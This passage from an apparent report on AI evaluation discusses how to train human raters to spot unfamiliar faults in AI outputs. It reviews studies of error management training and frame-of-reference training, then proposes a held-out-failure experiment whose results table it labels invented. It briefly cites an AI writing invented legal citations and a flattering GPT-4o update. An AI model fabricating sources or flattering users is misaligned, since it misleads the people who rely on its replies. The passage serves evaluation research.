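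The frequent users had mostly used ChatGPT, so Claude's articles were close to a test on unfamiliar material. One reader caught 96.7% of GPT-4o's articles without mislabeling any human-written ones, but on the set with Claude's articles, the same reader caught 80% and mislabeled 30% of the human-written ones. This reader had never used Claude and relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses. Three others who had never used Claude still caught at least 96.7% of its articles. Raters who do equally well on familiar material can therefore differ widely on new material, so a company can't rely on their scores on familiar faults to choose who should look for new ones.

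### Training that encourages errors

The strongest evidence that training can prepare people for new problems comes from outside AI evaluation. In error management training, learners get basic information about a task, such as how a computer program is organized, then work on hard problems without being told the solutions. The trainer encourages learners to make errors and learn from them, with slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!"

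In a 2008 meta-analysis, Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. The studies compared this method with step-by-step instruction or with exploration in which nobody encouraged errors. Keith and Frese measured the benefit as Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean with error training} - \text{mean with other training}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

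| Comparison | Studies | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 24 | 0.44 |
| Performance during training | 4 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Performance after training | 20 | 0.56 |
| Tasks similar to those in training | 13 | 0.20 |
| Tasks that needed a new solution | 11 | 0.80 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a $d$ of 0.80 means that the average person with error training did better than about 79% of the comparison group. For a $d$ of 0.20, the figure is 58%. Clark and colleagues' examples had a $d$ of 0.25 on a task identical to the practice task.

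Some of the contrast between similar and new tasks may come from how Keith and Frese grouped the studies. They put all 24 in one of the two groups, including the four that measured performance only during training. Judging by the sample sizes, most of those four must be in the group with similar tasks, where they would pull the average down. But *Self-regulatory processes in error management training* found a similar pattern in a single experiment with 110 students learning a computer program. Students whose training encouraged errors did worse during training than students whose training avoided them, but better on new tasks.

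Keith and Frese think making errors teaches people to plan, check their own progress and stay calm when something goes wrong. These habits would also help a rater judge an output that no criterion covers. Most of the benefit seems to come from working without step-by-step guidance, since error training beat step-by-step instruction by 0.58 but beat exploration without encouragement by only 0.19.

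The results may not carry over to raters. Of the 24 studies, 21 taught computer skills, the other three used computerized decision tasks, and none measured performance on the job. Raters also usually get less feedback than people learning a word processor, who see at once when a table appears in the wrong place. The average effect was 0.56 when the task gave clear feedback and 0.19 when it didn't, but neither the 0.19 nor the difference between the two was statistically significant. A company that used this method would have to tell raters what they had missed.

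It may be enough to study other people's errors. Keith and Frese describe a 2006 experiment by Joung and colleagues in which firefighters read stories based on real fires. One group read stories in which the officer in charge made mistakes, such as asking for too few resources, while the other read about successes. The group that had read about mistakes then identified more problems in new stories. This task is much closer to a rater's job than learning software is, because the firefighters, like raters, were looking for faults in a written account.

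### Teaching raters a shared standard

Employers who want consistent ratings of their staff often use frame-of-reference training. The trainer defines each quality being rated and describes what poor, average and good performance look like. Raters then score a recorded example and compare their scores. Finally, the trainer tells them what score a group of experts gave and why.

The method works well for its purpose. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis, found that it improves accuracy, though more on some measures than on others. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) gives the average effect as 0.50, compared with 0.83 in a smaller meta-analysis from 1994. *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy* (Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues,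 2023), a randomized trial, found that physical therapists who took two 90-minute online sessions gave scores closer to the correct ones than colleagues who had studied only the rubric.

Training can greatly increase agreement between raters. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* (2024), a study of ratings of young doctors' teaching, the intraclass correlation between raters rose from 0.04 to 0.64 after training.

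However, accuracy in this research usually means closeness to the experts' scores. Suppose a panel gives an AI-written legal memo 4 out of 5 because nobody on it notices that one of the cited cases doesn't exist. Three trainees also give it a 4, and a fourth, who looks up the case, gives it a 2. The fourth trainee has the worst accuracy score. If the trainer simply explains why a 4 is right, that trainee may learn to stop looking up cases. If the panel had noticed the invented case, the same training would have taught everyone to check citations, but then an invented citation would no longer be an unfamiliar failure.

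Even by the usual measure, raters can agree more without becoming more accurate. *Rater training* describes an experiment that tested the parts of the method separately. Instruction in the shared standard improved agreement between raters, but did not make them more accurate than a carefully designed control group. Repeated practice ratings did improve accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. A company with time for only one should therefore choose practice with feedback over a longer explanation of the rubric.

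Results from medical schools are mixed too. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of training for examiners who watch students treat patients in practical exams. Most attempts to align examiners' standards used frame-of-reference methods. Some made scores slightly more reliable or accurate, while others changed little or made examiners stricter. The benefits were clearest for students close to the pass mark.

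Thampy and colleagues also point out that there is no agreement on whether training should make examiners' scores converge or make them share the same reasoning. Shared reasoning seems more useful for novel failures. Knowing only that a certain memo deserves a 4 is little help with a different memo, but a rater who understands that a lawyer may rely on each citation in court has a reason to check things the panel never mentioned.

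### Training methods for raters

These findings suggest five exercises that a company could combine.

To use **contrasting cases**, a trainer takes a sound reply and changes one thing, such as the dose of a drug. Raters see both versions without labels, write down what differs and decide whether it matters to the user. In some pairs, the change is harmless, so raters also learn which differences to ignore. The comparison training by Clark and colleagues was similar, but their paired texts differed in almost every sentence, which made it hard to learn which differences were important.

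To teach the reasons behind rules, the trainer starts with a criterion, such as "the reply does not tell a patient to stop a prescribed medicine", and explains that patients may act on the reply before a doctor can examine them. Raters then judge a reply that tells a patient to double the dose, which the rule doesn't mention but which raises the same concern. They also judge a summary of a novel in which a character stops taking her tablets. The rule's wording might seem to cover this summary, but the reason for the rule doesn't apply.

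In **prediction before the verdict**, raters write down their verdict and the reason for it before seeing an expert's. If they saw the expert's verdict first, many would probably believe they would have reached it anyway. The written reasons also help identify raters who gave the right verdict on the wrong grounds. Red-teamers could similarly write down how they expect a model to respond before they send a prompt, since a surprising response is worth a closer look.

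In **feedback on misses**, trainers show raters the exact passage they overlooked and ask what could have led them to check it. Raters also need to see their false alarms, or they may just learn to flag more, as the workers who compared pairs did. Unlike failures on gold items, errors in these sessions shouldn't affect pay. Raters can also learn from accounts of other people's misses, such as the flattering GPT-4o update, as the firefighters learned from stories.

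Raters can rotate between sessions in which they apply a list of criteria and sessions in which they read without one and report whatever worries them most. Keith and Frese cite a 1979 experiment in which people practiced three movements, either one at a time or in random order. Those who practiced one at a time did better during training, but those who mixed them did better on a later task. Mixing the two kinds of session might likewise help raters notice when a list isn't enough.

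The table gives the closest test of each method among the studies described here.

| Method | Closest test | Who took part, and the result |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting cases | Paired texts (Clark and colleagues) | Crowdworkers identifying AI text: 53% correct, compared with 50% untrained; not significant |
| Reasons behind rules | Explanations after practice texts (Clark and colleagues) | Crowdworkers identifying AI text: 55% correct, but the explanations came together with practice |
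| Prediction before the verdict | Practice ratings (*Rater training*) | Raters outside AI evaluation: more accurate, especially with feedback |
| Feedback on misses | The answer after each pair (Milička and colleagues) | Czech speakers identifying AI text: 65.1% correct, compared with 55.4% without feedback |
| Rotation | Mixed-order practice (Shea and Morgan, 1979) | People learning movements: better on a later task |

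All of these participants were people, but none was looking for unlisted faults in AI outputs, so all five methods are still proposals for that purpose. The evidence for red-teamers is even more indirect. Feffer and colleagues note that earlier research on crowdworkers had tested the effect of clear instructions and examples on compliance with a task, but not whether role-play or explicit definitions of harm help people attack a model. Their own experiment used AI attackers and varied the instructions they were given, so it can't show how people improve with practice.

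### A test with held-out failures

Machine learning researchers test a model on examples kept out of its training. An evaluator could test raters the same way, but would have to hold out whole classes of failure. A rater who practiced on wrong doses of one drug and then catches a wrong dose of another has only applied what the training covered.

Suppose the researchers choose 12 types of fault, including wrong doses, invented studies and unsafe reassurance. Half of the raters train on six types, and the other half train on the remaining six, so that the results don't depend on one set being easier to spot. Each rater's guideline, examples and feedback leave out the six types that the rater doesn't train on.

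They then randomly assign 240 raters to four groups of 60. Two groups get a detailed guideline and two get a short one. Within each pair, one group receives conventional training, in which a trainer demonstrates how to apply the guideline, and the other does the five exercises above. All groups have the same hours, pay and practice outputs. Comparing the four groups separates the effect of the guideline from the effect of the training.

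Afterwards, every rater reads 120 new outputs. Of these, 108 are sound and 12 contain one fault each, one from each of the 12 classes. Raters may flag anything but must explain each flag. Each group has 60 raters and six held-out classes, which gives it 360 chances to catch a fault of a kind it wasn't trained on.

The researchers compare the share of faults that raters catch, $H$, with the share of sound outputs they flag, $F$. A standard measure of how well people separate the two is

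$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. A rater who flags faulty and sound outputs equally often has a $d'$ of 0, however many faults they catch. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, $d'$ was about 0 without training and 0.3 after the examples.

People who don't know which group a rater was in also score the explanations. In a good explanation, the rater identifies the right passage, says why it matters, and describes the fault well enough for someone else to find it in another output. The scores help separate raters who understood a problem from those who flagged the output by luck or for an irrelevant reason.

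The results in this table are invented.

| Guideline and training | Trained faults caught | Held-out faults caught | Sound outputs flagged | $d'$ for held-out faults | Held-out faults caught and well explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, conventional | 85% | 20% | 4% | 0.91 | 17% |
| Short, conventional | 65% | 30% | 12% | 0.65 | 22% |
| Detailed, with exercises | 82% | 40% | 6% | 1.30 | 36% |
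| Short, with exercises | 70% | 45% | 20% | 0.72 | 30% |

The group with the short guideline and exercises caught the most held-out faults, but it also flagged a fifth of the sound outputs and explained fewer of the held-out faults well than the group with the detailed guideline and exercises. Given these numbers, a company should keep its detailed guideline and change its training.

If the short guideline led to a higher $d'$ for held-out faults under both kinds of training, the extra detail in the longer one would be making unfamiliar faults harder to detect. The company would have to weigh this against the listed faults that raters would miss without the detail. If the exercises improved results only for trained faults, they would be useful only for teaching a checklist. If every group had a $d'$ near 0 for held-out faults, the company would do better to hire people with more knowledge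 of the subject, or to give each output to several readers who notice different things.

The answer may also depend on the raters, so the researchers should run the test separately with crowdworkers and experts. Experts may already know a class of fault that the guideline omits. To allow for this, the researchers could ask similar people beforehand to list every fault they would look for, and analyze separately the classes that nobody mentions.

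### Why a held-out failure stays new only once

A held-out class of failure stops being novel as soon as raters learn about it. If a rater discovers an invented study in one output, they will probably check the studies in the next. From then on, the test measures how well they look for a known fault. The same happens if the researchers give feedback during the test, or if one rater tells others what to expect.

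A small leak can look like successful training. Suppose raters catch 20% of held-out faults when they don't expect them and 85% when they do. If a fifth of the raters have heard about the faults, the group will catch

$$0.8 \times 20\% + 0.2 \times 85\% = 33\%$$

The researchers might credit the extra 13 percentage points to the training, so the design above shows each rater each held-out class only once. The researchers should also give no feedback until everyone has finished, and then ask raters what they had heard about the test. Afterwards, the company can add the held-out faults to its guideline, but it will need new faults to test the same raters again.

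The planted faults are new only to the raters, because the researchers had to think of them first. The test can include faults that a guideline leaves out, but not faults that nobody has imagined. Those can appear only by accident, in outputs that the researchers believed were sound. Independent experts should therefore read every "sound" output that a rater flagged before anyone counts the flag as a false alarm, because a few flags may be correct.
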